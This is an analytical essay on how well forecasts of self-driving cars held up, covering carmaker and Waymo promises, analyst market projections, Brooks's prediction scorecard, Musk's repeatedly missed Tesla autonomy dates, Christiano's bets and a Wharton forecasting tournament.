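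In 2016 Carlos Ghosn, who ran Renault and Nissan, forecast "the autonomous car in urban conditions" for 2020 and "probably 2025 for the driverless car". The autonomous car would still have had someone in the driver's seat. Driverless Future's list attributes to him a January 2013 promise of driverless cars by the end of the decade, which would make the deadline 2020 rather than 2025. Ghosn missed both dates for driverless cars.

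The gap between what executives said and what headlines reported explains why people in 2021 felt cheated of a family car that drives itself, which few executives had promised for that year. But even if each statement is read narrowly, almost every company missed its date. Ford did not deliver its Level 4 taxi on time, and Volvo did not have its highway car by 2021.

### Waymo's vehicle orders

Waymo made its largest forecasts in contracts with carmakers. In March 2018 it announced a deal for up to 20,000 electric Jaguar I-Pace cars, to be built in the first two years of production, and said they could serve a million trips a day. Two months later Fiat Chrysler agreed to supply up to 62,000 Pacifica minivans. The two deals covered up to 82,000 vehicles, when Waymo's fleet numbered in the hundreds and it had not yet opened a taxi service to the public.

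Waymo took only a small part of that number. It retired the minivans in 2023 after running a few hundred of them. Brooks reports that in May 2025 Waymo had 1,500 Jaguars, had stopped taking deliveries, and was preparing 2,000 more at a factory in Arizona. That makes at most 3,500 Jaguars, less than a fifth of the order, and several years late.

The forecast of a million trips a day was bolder than the forecast of 20,000 cars. It works out to 50 trips a day for each car, or one every 29 minutes around the clock, with no allowance for charging, cleaning or quiet hours. In September 2026, its record month in California, Waymo gave only about a twentieth of the forecast number of rides a day there.

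Waymo's orders for up to 82,000 vehicles are better evidence of what insiders believed than any speech, because Waymo had driven more driverless miles than any rival and its suppliers would have to plan factories around the orders. The evidence is weakened by the words "up to", which left Waymo free to buy fewer cars and made the orders more like options. A company might place such orders if it thought it had, say, a one in four chance of needing that many vehicles and did not want to run short. The deals still show that Waymo's managers thought very fast growth was plausible enough to prepare for, in a year when the company had its best information yet about how its cars failed.

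### Analysts and their market forecasts

Analysts mostly forecast numbers of cars. The most widely repeated figure was 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, from BI Intelligence, the research arm of the news site Business Insider. BI Intelligence counted any car that could accelerate, brake and steer with limited or no action by the driver. That definition includes Level 2, so the forecast may well have come true. People who repeated the number rarely gave the definition. If only driverless cars count, the forecast was too high by a factor of many thousands.

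Juniper Research, a British market analyst, forecast almost 20 million fully autonomous or self-driving vehicles by 2025 and expected consumers to start buying them in large numbers in 2021, according to The Fast Mode's *20 million fully autonomous self-driving vehicles to be on the road*. Brooks quotes an estimate of 1,836 Waymo cars across five cities in August 2025. Other operators, most of them Chinese, had perhaps a few thousand more, so Juniper's forecast was several thousand times too high.

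The boldest forecast came from RethinkX, a think tank. In 2017 its founders, James Arbib and Tony Seba, argued that autonomous electric cars owned by fleets would provide 95% of the miles Americans travel by car within ten years of regulators approving them. They gave 2030 as the date, though Agrawal and colleagues record it as 2031. Arbib and Seba reasoned that a shared driverless electric taxi would cost so much less per mile than a private car that most households would stop buying cars. They assumed that these taxis would be available everywhere from the start, and their argument depends on this. Americans drive almost nine billion miles a day, according to a *Washington Post* figure cited by Brooks (2025). By the middle of 2026, Waymo had covered close to 275 million driverless miles in total, about 3% of what Americans drive in one day.

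Forecasts from consultancies and banks were more moderate and have since come down. McKinsey estimated in 2016 that up to 15% of new cars sold in 2030 could be fully autonomous, once the technical and regulatory problems were solved. In 2024 Goldman Sachs forecast that Level 4 cars would make up about 2.5% of sales in 2030. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a joint analysis by BCG and the World Economic Forum, concludes that mainstream deployment will take longer than forecasts of wide adoption in the 2020s implied.

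Academic and government studies were not much more cautious. Agrawal and colleagues found 67 original forecasts in 43 sources published up to September 2022. Most of those that predicted the automated share of the American fleet put it at 10% to 25% by 2030 and more than half by 2050. In 2018, Yankelevich and colleagues expected Level 4 cars to make up 20% of the fleet by 2028. Americans own roughly 280 million cars and light trucks, so even a 10% share in 2030 would mean about 28 million automated vehicles. None of these deadlines has arrived, but meeting the earlier ones would now take extraordinary growth from a few thousand robotaxis.

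### Brooks's chart of twenty predictions

The best-known summary of these forecasts is Brooks's chart of twenty predictions, which he has reprinted nearly every January. He found that none of the eighteen executive predictions now due had come true. People quote this result as though it were a measured failure rate, so it matters where the predictions came from.

Brooks (2021) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* that his chart of forecasts is a snapshot of a web page on March 27, 2017, minus a few entries that did not fit on his slide. He wrote a year later that he had scraped it from a "driverless future" site. That description matches the site Driverless Future, whose page lists 26 forecasts made between 2012 and 2017, each with a link to a news story. All but one of the forecasts predate the snapshot.

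That page is a fair collection of what was in the news, but its forecasts were not independent. Three came from Ford executives, and Nissan, Audi and Tesla each supplied two. Ten of the 26 have 2020 or 2021 as their only deadline. The executives read the same reports, hired from the same few laboratories and watched one another's announcements, so one shared mistake about how hard the remaining work would be could have made most of the forecasts wrong. The misses strongly suggest that the industry was wrong about one thing, but they are weak evidence of how often technology executives are wrong in general.

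Lists of forecasts drawn from news coverage also tend to leave out cautious ones, because a company that privately expected driverless cars in 2035 had no reason to announce it. Some slower forecasts were included. Robert Hartwig, president of the industry-funded Insurance Information Institute, said in 2013 that truly autonomous vehicles would take 15 to 20 years to populate American roads. Members of the engineers' association IEEE expected up to 75% of vehicles to be autonomous by 2040.

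Brooks's totals are slightly inconsistent. He counted 21 predictions in January 2021, 23 a year later and 20 in 2026. In January 2022 he had 17 already past due, and by his own account one more fell due in 2024 and three in 2025. That would make 21 due by now instead of 18. But two predictions remain open in every version, and his verdict on the rest never depended on the total.

Brooks's verdict depends on what he counts as driverless. In January 2021 he rejected Waymo's service in Chandler, which had opened to the public in October 2020, because he objected to its use of remote staff. The General Motors entry is based on a 2016 statement by Richard Holman, the company's head of foresight, that most people in the industry expected self-driving cars on the road by 2020 or sooner. If Waymo's cars count, that forecast came true with less than three months to spare.

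Jaguar Land Rover's research director said in 2014 that fully autonomous driving would come to the company's cars within ten years. Brooks marked this forecast as failed at the end of 2024. By then, driverless Jaguars were carrying passengers around San Francisco every day, but they used Waymo's software and nobody could buy one. Brooks is right that the forecast failed in the sense the company meant, though it could count as correct if read literally.

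In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) softens his rule for one of his own predictions. He now accepts services with remote staff when he judges whether 50 large American cities will have driverless taxis before 2028. Under the same rule, Holman's entry in the chart would count as correct, as would perhaps one or two others about the industry as a whole. None of the promises that companies made about their own products would, and those make up most of the list. "Almost none came true" is therefore a better summary than "none came true". The difference matters little for judging carmakers but more for judging how wrong the industry was about the first driverless service.

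### What incentives did to the dates

Companies benefited from promising early dates. Ford's release announced four investments and partnerships, and a plan to double its staff in Silicon Valley, alongside the promise for 2021. The engineers it wanted could also choose Google or Uber, and a carmaker with no date would have looked like a poor place to build driverless cars. General Motors paid $581 million for Cruise in 2016, by Emerj's figure, and a company making such a large purchase needs to explain when it will pay off. Brooks believes that Tesla's forecasts raised its share price. Analysts also worked for clients with a stake in the technology. Intel commissioned a study in which Strategy Analytics valued the future market at up to $7 trillion a year in 2050. The study appeared a few months after Intel agreed to buy Mobileye, a maker of driving-assistance systems.

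Knowing that companies had a motive does not show how much it affected their dates. Nobody outside these companies has seen what their engineers privately expected, so the best available test is to compare company dates with forecasts by people who had less to gain. Agrawal and colleagues did this by measuring the time between each forecast and the date it predicted.

| Forecasts of when automated cars would be available | Number | Median years ahead |
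|---|---|---|
| Companies, cars for private buyers | 20 | 4.5 |
| Companies, ride-hailing, taxis and delivery | 10 | 3.5 |
| Published studies, Level 4, earliest date given | 7 | 5 |
| Published studies, Level 5, earliest date given | 8 | 13 |

Published studies forecast Level 4, the level most companies had in mind, only about a year further ahead than the companies did. If self-interest were the main cause of the companies' early dates, the studies' dates should have been much later. However, the samples are small, the company forecasts come from a search of news and press releases that the researchers do not claim was complete, and many studies borrowed their expectations from the companies. Agrawal and colleagues found that most timelines in the articles they reviewed were cited from other sources. Still, salesmanship probably accounts for a year or two of the error and shared belief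 for much of the rest.

Fear of standing apart is another pressure, even on people with nothing to sell. Brooks says technologists dread looking stupid later for having been timid pessimists, and he thinks this makes them embrace whatever has become popular. The United States Secretary of Transportation, who had no car to sell, told the Frankfurt motor show in 2015 that driverless cars would be in use all over the world by 2025.

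Some people in the industry were more cautious. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said that nobody in the car or computer industry was close to Level 5. Emerj reports that in 2016 he thought it very likely that several companies would have Level 4 cars operating in specific areas within a decade. That forecast, which specified a level of automation and a kind of place and allowed twice as much time as Ford's, came true early. In 2018, the year Waymo ordered its 82,000 vehicles, John Krafcik, then its chief executive, said that Level 5 would never exist.

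After 2019 some insiders may have become too pessimistic. Agrawal and colleagues list a 2022 statement from Zoox that the technology needed for deployment was 20 to 30 years away. By the end of 2025 Zoox was giving free driverless rides in Las Vegas, in vehicles without steering wheels. The statement may have been about cars that can drive anywhere, in which case it could still prove right.

### Whether a press release is a forecast

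Ford announced an "intent" and Volvo's chief executive spoke of an "ambition", words that suggest a target rather than a forecast. A forecast is what the speaker thinks will probably happen, whereas a manager may reasonably set a target that a team has only a modest chance of hitting, to give it something to aim at. Urmson's remark about his son was plainly a target. American securities law also protects companies that miss such dates if they attached suitable warnings, so an optimistic target carries little legal risk.

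That defense has limits. None of the companies in the table attached a probability to its date, so the public could not tell how likely the company thought it was to meet it. A company that names a year, an automation level and a production volume encourages suppliers, investors and city planners to prepare, and knows they will. It is fair to hold Ford to 2021, but less fair to treat its press release as evidence of what well-informed people thought most likely.

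Forecasts about the industry as a whole are better evidence, because the people who made them were not committing their own staff to anything. Driverless Future includes several. Johann Jungwirth of Volkswagen expected the first self-driving cars on the market by 2019 but did not claim that they would be Volkswagens. Fields said in 2015 that fully autonomous cars would be available within five years, though not necessarily from Ford. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, said in 2012 that driverless cars would be available within ten years. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in October 2017 that fully autonomous cars would be on the road within four years.

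If these men meant a first public service somewhere, their forecasts were good. Waymo's service near Phoenix opened in October 2020, a year after Jungwirth's date, several months after Fields's, a year before Huang's and two years before Rattner's. If they meant cars that ordinary people could buy, they were all wrong, and the phrases "on the market" and "available" suggest that at least Jungwirth and Fields meant this. Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, was explicit about scale. He expected a large number of self-driving cars on the road by 2019 and mass production in full swing by 2021. In 2021, Waymo's public driverless service was still confined to the suburbs of Phoenix.

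## Tesla's repeated forecasts

Most companies named one date for their driverless cars and missed it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made more than 30 dated forecasts about self-driving Teslas since 2013, enough to check whether he learned from his misses.

### From caution to complete autonomy

In September 2013 Musk said that Teslas should be able to drive themselves for 90% of miles within three years. Ackerman reports in *Tesla Working Towards 90 Percent Autonomous Car Within Three Years* that Musk did not think fully autonomous cars were feasible yet, because "it's incredibly hard to get the last few percent". Torque News' *Tesla Motors confirms autonomous car self-driving plan for 2016* quotes him calling them "a bridge too far". Karpathy made much the same point 12 years later by counting the nines in a system's reliability (90%, 99%, 99.9%).

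Musk's later forecasts were less cautious. In September 2014 he expected full autopilot in five or six years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla will have self-driving cars in three years, Elon Musk says*. In October 2015 he expected full autonomy in about three years, and that December in about two. Electrek's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk drops his prediction of full autonomous driving* (2015) quotes his suggestion, also from that October, that forecasters measure progress in AI by checking each year whether their predicted dates have moved closer or further away. By that measure progress was very fast, since his own date had moved up by about two years in 15 months.

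Musk gave the December forecast in an interview with Korosec (2015), *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*. He meant a car that handles a whole trip with a lower risk of accident than a human driver, and he expected regulators to need at least another year to approve it. In the same interview he played down a hacker's homemade self-driving car, saying "Demoware is easy; production software is hard," but he still thought that thousands of people could finish the job in two years.

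### A horizon that stayed near one year

The table lists 14 of Musk's forecasts. Each horizon runs from the month of the statement to the last month his wording allowed. The Drive reported his promise of a drive across the United States, and Gizmodo quoted the second date he gave for it. Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day* gives the 2019 robotaxi forecast in full. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026) and Fortune (2025) include the July 2025 forecasts.

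| Made | Where | What Musk expected | Deadline | Horizon (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | *Financial Times* interview | Self-driving for 90% of miles | September 2016 | 36 |
| September 2014 | Nikkei interview | Full autopilot | September 2020 | 72 |
| October 2015 | Talk at Stanford | Full autonomy | October 2018 | 36 |
| December 2015 | *Fortune* interview | Complete autonomy | December 2017 | 24 |
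| October 2016 | Call with reporters | A drive from Los Angeles to New York with no human input | December 2017 | 14 |
| February 2018 | Earnings call | A coast-to-coast drive | August 2018 | 6 |
| April 2019 | Investor event | Over a million robotaxis | December 2020 | 20 |
| July 2020 | Shanghai AI conference | Basic functions of Level 5 | December 2020 | 5 |
| January 2021 | Earnings call | Driving more reliable than a human's | December 2021 | 11 |
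| July 2023 | Shanghai AI conference | Level 4 or 5 | December 2023 | 5 |
| October 2024 | Cybercab unveiling | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | December 2025 | 14 |
| July 2025 | Earnings call | Autonomous ride-hailing for half the US population | December 2025 | 5 |
| July 2025 | Earnings call | Owners can add their own cars to the taxi network | December 2026 | 17 |
| January 2026 | Earnings call | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the United States | December 2026 | 11 |

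Tesla missed all twelve deadlines that fell before 2026. The first four forecasts were made an average of 42 months before their deadlines. For the ten since October 2016, the average is just under 11 months, and it barely changed over that decade, from 11.2 months for the earlier five to 10.4 for the later five. Differences between rows depend mostly on the time of year, because Musk nearly always named the end of the current year or the next.

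In December 2015, Musk expected complete autonomy by December 2017. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, now Tesla's head of AI, told investors that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars "somewhere around Q2 next year", which means June 2027 at the latest. If the first forecast had been right, the expected date would not have moved. Over those 130 months it slipped by 114 months, or about ten and a half months per year, which is very slow progress by the measure Musk proposed in 2015.

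Musk named dates for some form of full autonomy in every year from 2017 to 2023, and again in 2025. If each forecast had had an even chance of coming true, the chance of all eight failing would have been about 1 in 256, and he had said he was "very confident" or "highly confident" of some of them. Forecasting the same wait each time can be reasonable if success depends on a single discovery that might come at any time, because the expected wait then stays the same however long engineers have already waited. Even then, a long run of misses is evidence that the expected wait is longer than a year, and a forecaster who learned from them would have forecast a longer wait.

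In July 2023 Musk said his forecasts had been wrong before and might be wrong again, and in October 2024 he called himself a little optimistic about time frames. He continued to give the current year or the next one as his forecast.

### The goal got easier as the date moved

Musk's expectations fell further than the forecast horizon suggests, because he was also forecasting something easier by the end. His 2014 forecast was mainly about highways. Ackerman's *Musk Promises 90% Autopilot for Teslas in 2015, Doesn't Say How* quotes him as expecting 90% of a Tesla's miles to be on autopilot the next year, "for sure highway travel". Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015, and it could steer and change lanes on highways while the driver supervised. The 2014 forecast was one of his better ones if it is read as a forecast of Level 2 highway driving.

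From late 2015 to 2018, Elon Musk's goal for Tesla was a car that could drive itself anywhere. In January 2016 he said that within about two years an owner in Los Angeles would be able to summon a car from New York.

In April 2019 Musk split the goal into three steps, according to remarks quoted by Dennin. The first was a "feature-complete" car, which can attempt every part of a trip even if it often makes mistakes. The second was a car reliable enough that the person inside need not pay attention, and the third was a car reliable enough to convince regulators. Musk expected the first step by the end of 2019, the second by mid-2020 and the third, in some places, by the end of 2020. Tesla gave a small group of customers software for city streets in October 2020, about ten months after his date for the first step. In November 2022 it opened the software to every North American owner who had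 bought the package. Drivers had to supervise it constantly, and they still must with the current version, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is Level 2. Tesla first reached the second step in 2026, in a few taxis.

Fortune (2019) read Musk's 2019 forecast of a million robotaxis generously, taking him to mean that more than a million cars would have the necessary hardware by mid-2020 and that a software update would then turn the feature on. On that reading the forecast was mostly about car production, but it still failed. In a question for the October 2026 earnings call, shareholders said Tesla had acknowledged that cars with Hardware 3, the computer it presented at the 2019 event, cannot support unsupervised driving. Lambert reports that Tesla skipped the question, although it ranked fifth by shares.

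Since October 2024, Musk has mostly forecast unsupervised driving in chosen states and cities. That is a Level 4 service like the one Waymo was already running, and a much smaller goal than the Level 5 car he had promised earlier.

Musk often added that regulators might cause delays, but his early forecasts would have failed anyway because the software still needed human supervision. In January 2021, he said he was highly confident that a Tesla would drive better than humans that year. Two months later, news reports revealed that Tesla had told California's DMV that Full Self-Driving was not capable of autonomous driving.

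### Tesla's taxi service at the end of 2026

Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin on June 22, 2025, with 10 to 12 Model Y cars, a small group of invited riders and a safety monitor in each car. Musk had said in January that the service would be unsupervised. In October, Engadget's *Tesla's profits plunge despite record revenue and deliveries* reported that he expected cars with no drivers in parts of Austin by the end of the year. Tesla began running a few cars without monitors in January 2026, only weeks later than he had forecast.

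Tesla took months more to extend driverless operation from a few cars to the whole fleet. In August, Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet only then appeared to be running without monitors. Whether Tesla's service became driverless in January or in August depends on whether one driverless car is enough to count.

Tesla extended unsupervised rides to Dallas and Houston in April, to Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, and to Fort Worth and San Antonio in November. Many of the service areas are small, including those in Orlando and Tampa, which cover about 25 square miles each. In the largest area, the San Francisco Bay Area, every car has a safety driver.

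Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin on September 3 and in Dallas in November. These cars are the best evidence that Tesla operates without supervision in the vehicle, since nobody inside could take over. They don't show how much help the cars get from remote staff.

Tesla reported more than 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) and one million in early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). The total was nearly two million by the end of September, according to a Chinese report on Tesla's quarterly results (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). On December 2 Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles but did not say whether these included supervised ones (Kothari,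 *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Tesla had driven roughly two million supervised taxi miles by July, so if the ten million includes them, the unsupervised total is at most about eight million.

Counts of cars also differ. On December 4 the Texas registry of automated vehicles listed 1,958 Teslas, 1,224 of them Cybercabs. Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies partly on sightings by the public, put the whole fleet at just over 1,300, according to Kothari. The two figures are compatible because the state counts vehicles with permission to operate and the website tries to count those in use. The website's figure is probably closer to the size of the actual service, though it depends partly on what volunteers notice.

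American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards. In September the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an audit of Tesla's certification of the Cybercab. The agency reportedly sent the company 21 requests, with answers due by October 30.

Musk declared in October that Tesla's Robotaxi had beaten Waymo. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, found that Tesla had driven more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week, but that Waymo drove seven times as many nationally.

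### The forecasts for the end of 2026

Four of Musk's forecasts fall due at the end of December 2026.

| Forecast | Made | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercab in production in 2026 | October 2024 | Met: production began in April, slowly at first |
| Millions of Teslas driving fully autonomously | April 2025 | Between about 1,300 and a few thousand |
| Owners can add their own cars to the taxi network | July 2025 | Tesla now expects this in 2027 |
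| Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the country, and in dozens of major cities | January 2026 | Eight metropolitan areas in two states |

The forecast of millions of cars was about a thousand times too high. The forecast that Tesla would cover a quarter to half of the country was also wrong, whether measured by population or area. Texas and Florida together have about a sixth of the American population, and Tesla serves only parts of eight metropolitan areas in them, a total of about 1,600 square miles. Regulation partly explains why the coverage forecast was wrong. Musk had made it conditional on approval, and Kothari notes that Texas and Florida restrict driverless cars less than other states do.

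Musk met his forecast for building the Cybercab, which was largely within Tesla's control. He also correctly forecast that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home by June 28, 2025, a trip of about 15 miles for which Tesla chose the route and the day. He did much worse on forecasts that required software to work unsupervised for large numbers of customers. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, reports that Tesla may sell some Cybercabs by the end of the year, but buyers would not yet be able to use them.

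### Corporate puffery

In February 2023 a group of Tesla investors sued the company, alleging that Musk had committed securities fraud with misleading statements about when the cars would drive themselves. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery". In American law, puffery is optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The judge left the investors free to file again.

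If Tesla's lawyers argue that nobody should have relied on Musk's statements, the statements are poor evidence of what informed people expected. Investors may have discounted them well before the court did. Fortune reported in 2019 that Tesla's shares fell 3.9% around the event where he promised a million robotaxis. Musk also has a personal stake in robotaxis. In November 2025, shareholders approved a pay package for him worth up to $1 trillion, and one of its targets is a million robotaxis in operation, the number he had promised for 2020.

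But the ruling was about legal liability, not whether Musk believed what he said. His forecast that "next year for sure, we will have over a million robo taxis" was specific. Many customers paid in advance for unsupervised driving, so some clearly took him at his word.

Musk's dozens of missed dates are best counted as one repeated mistake by a forecaster with a strong interest in early dates. Counting them separately would greatly exaggerate how often experts were too optimistic. Musk's misses fit Todd's exception for company leaders, though the AI leaders' forecasts took at most three times as long as expected to come true. Tesla's first few driverless taxis came ten years after Musk's two-year forecast of December 2015, five times as long as he expected, and the car he described then is still not on sale.

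## Forecasts given as probabilities, bets and surveys

While Musk and the carmakers named dates without odds, other people stated probabilities, bet their own money, or answered surveys that researchers repeated every couple of years. Few of them stood to gain from predicting an early date the way a carmaker did, so their forecasts are better evidence of whether informed people in general were too optimistic.

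### Christiano's bets

In early 2016, Paul Christiano, an American researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, started betting at even odds that self-driving ride sharing would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he spoke to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, 50% to 60% by the middle of 2017, and below 50% by 2018.

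Christiano lost the bet. In July 2023 he thought that only Waymo's service in Phoenix, which had reached his standard in 2022, might count, and that San Francisco was close. Others pointed to Cruise, which took riders from a waiting list in several cities. The most generous list had eight cities, including some that Cruise had only announced or was hiring in.

He had reasoned in general terms that seven years was a long time and that people were too confident when they extrapolated from the limits of current technology. He had spent 10 to 20 hours reading about the field and an hour or two on the forecast itself. The sceptics included people in technology companies and universities. Three of them who worked on self-driving cars told him that even 50% seemed crazy.

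Those three conversations don't fit the common view that the industry fooled itself. Christiano thinks the evidence for wild optimism among experts consists mostly of company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk. A high valuation is weak evidence of optimism, because even a one in ten chance of taking over the taxi business is worth a lot of money. But three people are a tiny sample, and Christiano was recalling conversations from seven years earlier. The bets are stronger evidence, because anyone who takes the other side of an even bet to make money must think the event is less than 50% likely, though people who bet against an optimist are not a random sample of experts either.

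The sceptics may also have agreed with much of what carmakers were promising. An engineer could have expected a first service by 2021 and still thought it absurd to expect service in ten cities by 2023.

Looking back, Christiano thought he should have said 30% to 40% in 2016, which would still have made him more optimistic than most people he talked to. He did not think the sceptics had been proved right. In his view 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, since by 2023 the technology and the regulations were mature enough for deployment, and the timing depended on events that could have gone differently, such as the pandemic, which set back the whole ride-hailing business.

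### What one lost bet shows

The usual way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

| Probability given to ten cities by July 2023 | Score, since it did not happen | Score if it had happened | Average score if the true chance was 35% |
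|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (Christiano in 2016) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 35% (middle of his revised range) | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 10% (a firm sceptic) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.29 |

The last column comes from a simple formula. If a forecaster says p and the true chance is q, the average score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for misjudging the chance, and the second is the part due to luck, which no forecaster can remove. With q at 35%, the forecasts of 60% and 10% are both 25 points off, so both get the same penalty, 0.0625. This puts Christiano's remark about the sceptics into numbers, but it holds only if the true chance was near 35%, which nobody can check because the outcome in July 2023 was a single event.

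The outcome favours the sceptic's view over Christiano's less strongly than their scores of 0.01 and 0.36 suggest. Failure was 90% likely on the sceptic's view and 40% likely on Christiano's, a ratio of 2.25 to one. An observer who found the two views equally plausible in 2016 should now give the sceptic's a probability of about 69%. The dozen or so bets amount to one observation, because they all depended on nearly the same event.

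A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. Checking this takes many unrelated events, and even ten can mislead. If a forecaster says 60% about ten unrelated events that each have a 35% chance, six or more will still happen about one time in ten, and the forecaster will look well calibrated.

Christiano made a second forecast in July 2023, when a reader asked about the next five years. His median was 2.5 years, meaning he thought it as likely as not that by January 2026 members of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest American cities. His median was 3.5 years if each service also had to cover more than half of its city's commutes. He had first written 2 and 2.5 years, changed both within a minute, and told readers to take this as a sign of how unstable the numbers were.

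The first of these medians was close. Waymo had five cities at the end of 2025 and 13 operating areas by November 2026, three of which it had begun to open in September. It therefore reached its tenth during 2026, probably by September. Waymo at first admitted only invited riders in some of these areas, and Orlando is not one of the 50 largest cities, so a strict count may not have reached ten until October. Christiano's 30-month forecast was at most about nine months too short. For the 2016 bet, he had thought the corresponding wait would more likely than not be under seven and a quarter years, but it was a little over ten.

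### The Wharton tournament of 2017 and 2018

A crowd of amateurs forecast more questions than Christiano did, over much shorter periods. *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, by Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, describes a tournament that their program at the Wharton business school ran with Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. From July 2017 to August 2018, nearly 1,600 people made nearly 12,000 forecasts on 17 questions about the car industry. Eight questions concerned automated cars, and six of those were about the progress of the technology or its regulation.

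| Question | Crowd's early forecast | Crowd's forecast near the end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Waymo open a driverless service to the public before July 2018? | 75% | 15% | The organizers ruled yes in March 2018 |
| Will General Motors test an automated car in New York City before April 2018? | 70% | Near zero | No |
| Will the president sign a law exempting more automated vehicles from safety standards in 2017? | 30% | Near zero | No |
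| Will Audi sell a car with its Level 3 traffic-jam feature before July 20, 2018? | Near zero | Near zero, after a peak of 20% | No |
| How many companies will hold a California permit for testing without a driver on July 1, 2018? | One to three (70%) | None (over 90%) | None |
| How many crash reports involving automated cars will California receive in the first half of 2018? | Fewer than ten (90%) | 20 to 29 (just over 50%) | 26 |

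The crowd was too optimistic at first about New York, the California permits and the number of crashes. Kapoor and colleagues judge that it leaned towards optimism in the first half of six of the eight questions on automated cars. The General Motors question is a notable example because even a test with a safety driver would have counted. After General Motors announced the plan, the crowd put the chance at 70%. Within a few months the forecast fell to zero because of other work in California, the New York winter and then the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona.

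The crowd corrected its forecasts as news came in, usually well before the deadline, which is to its credit. But a forecast that becomes accurate a few weeks before the deadline mostly reflects what has already been reported.

The question about Waymo's service is listed as one of only two in the tournament on which the crowd was still wrong at the close. This is because the organizers counted rides for invited members of Waymo's early rider program and allowed an employee in any seat but the driver's. Such a service is neither open to the public nor driverless in the sense used so far. The crowd's 15% forecast has a squared error of 0.72 under the organizers' ruling and 0.02 under the stricter reading. Nearly every participant had put more than 80% on either yes or no, as one would expect if people read the rules differently, though Kapoor and colleagues attribute the doubters' view to legal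 liability, public mistrust and uncertainty about the technology.

Some participants were reliably better than others at forecasting this subject, at least for events less than a year away. The top-ranked forecaster had an average Brier score of 0.165 over 16 questions, against a median of 0.401 for the same questions. (Good Judgment adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the scores of yes-or-no questions.) Three of the top ten had also been in the top ten of the previous year's tournament, although only 143 people took part in both.

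### Brooks's earliest dates

Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, made forecasts over a longer period. He began by noting that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to be adopted after a proof of concept. He then gave most events an earliest date, marked "no earlier than". The table includes his dates for driverless cars on roads but not those for parking garages, delivery vehicles and flying cars.

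| Event | No earlier than | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops and limited hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| A freeway lane reserved for cars that are driving themselves | 2021 | None |
| Such a lane where the cars communicate and drive close together | 2024 | None |
| Driverless taxis in ten major cities | 2025 | Reached in 2026 |
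| A city closes a sizeable area to parking and human drivers | 2027 | None |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest cities | 2028 | Waymo has 13 operating areas |
| A taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere within its area | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco since 2024, with reservations |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet |

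An earliest date is wrong only if the event happens before it. Brooks gave 2021 as the earliest date for a freeway lane reserved for driverless cars. Nobody has reserved one, so his date counts as correct, and it would still count as correct if the first lane opened in 2060. His long run of correct entries therefore shows that he was seldom too pessimistic, which is impressive, but it cannot show that he avoided excessive optimism. The ten-city date is the best of them because the event followed within two years. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that his predictions, which also cover robots and spaceflight, had been a little too optimistic overall. He had also guessed that some city would ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and he now says that this prediction is in grave danger.

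The first and seventh rows are the doubtful ones. Waymo's service near Phoenix began less than three months before the forecast date of 2021, if the suburb of Chandler counts as part of a major city. The date for picking up and dropping off passengers anywhere was wrong by eight years, unless one accepts Brooks's reasons for leaving it open.

Brooks's main reason is that people help the cars, and he counts three groups of them at Waymo. Agents answer passengers who report a problem from inside the car. Remote staff send the cars commands, for example to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right. Gig workers, whom Waymo finds through an app called Honk, get around $20 a job to shut doors that passengers have left open. He contrasts this with his own company's warehouse robots, which run without remote staff.

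Only the second group matters to whether a car drives itself, and remote advice is compatible with Level 4. Brooks's 2018 entry specified a "driverless" taxi and did not mention remote staff. He says he meant really driverless, and he probably did, since few people outside the companies were thinking about remote assistance then. But he has since dropped that condition for his 50-city date, which was safe with or without it. If he also dropped it for the 2032 date, that date would be wrong.

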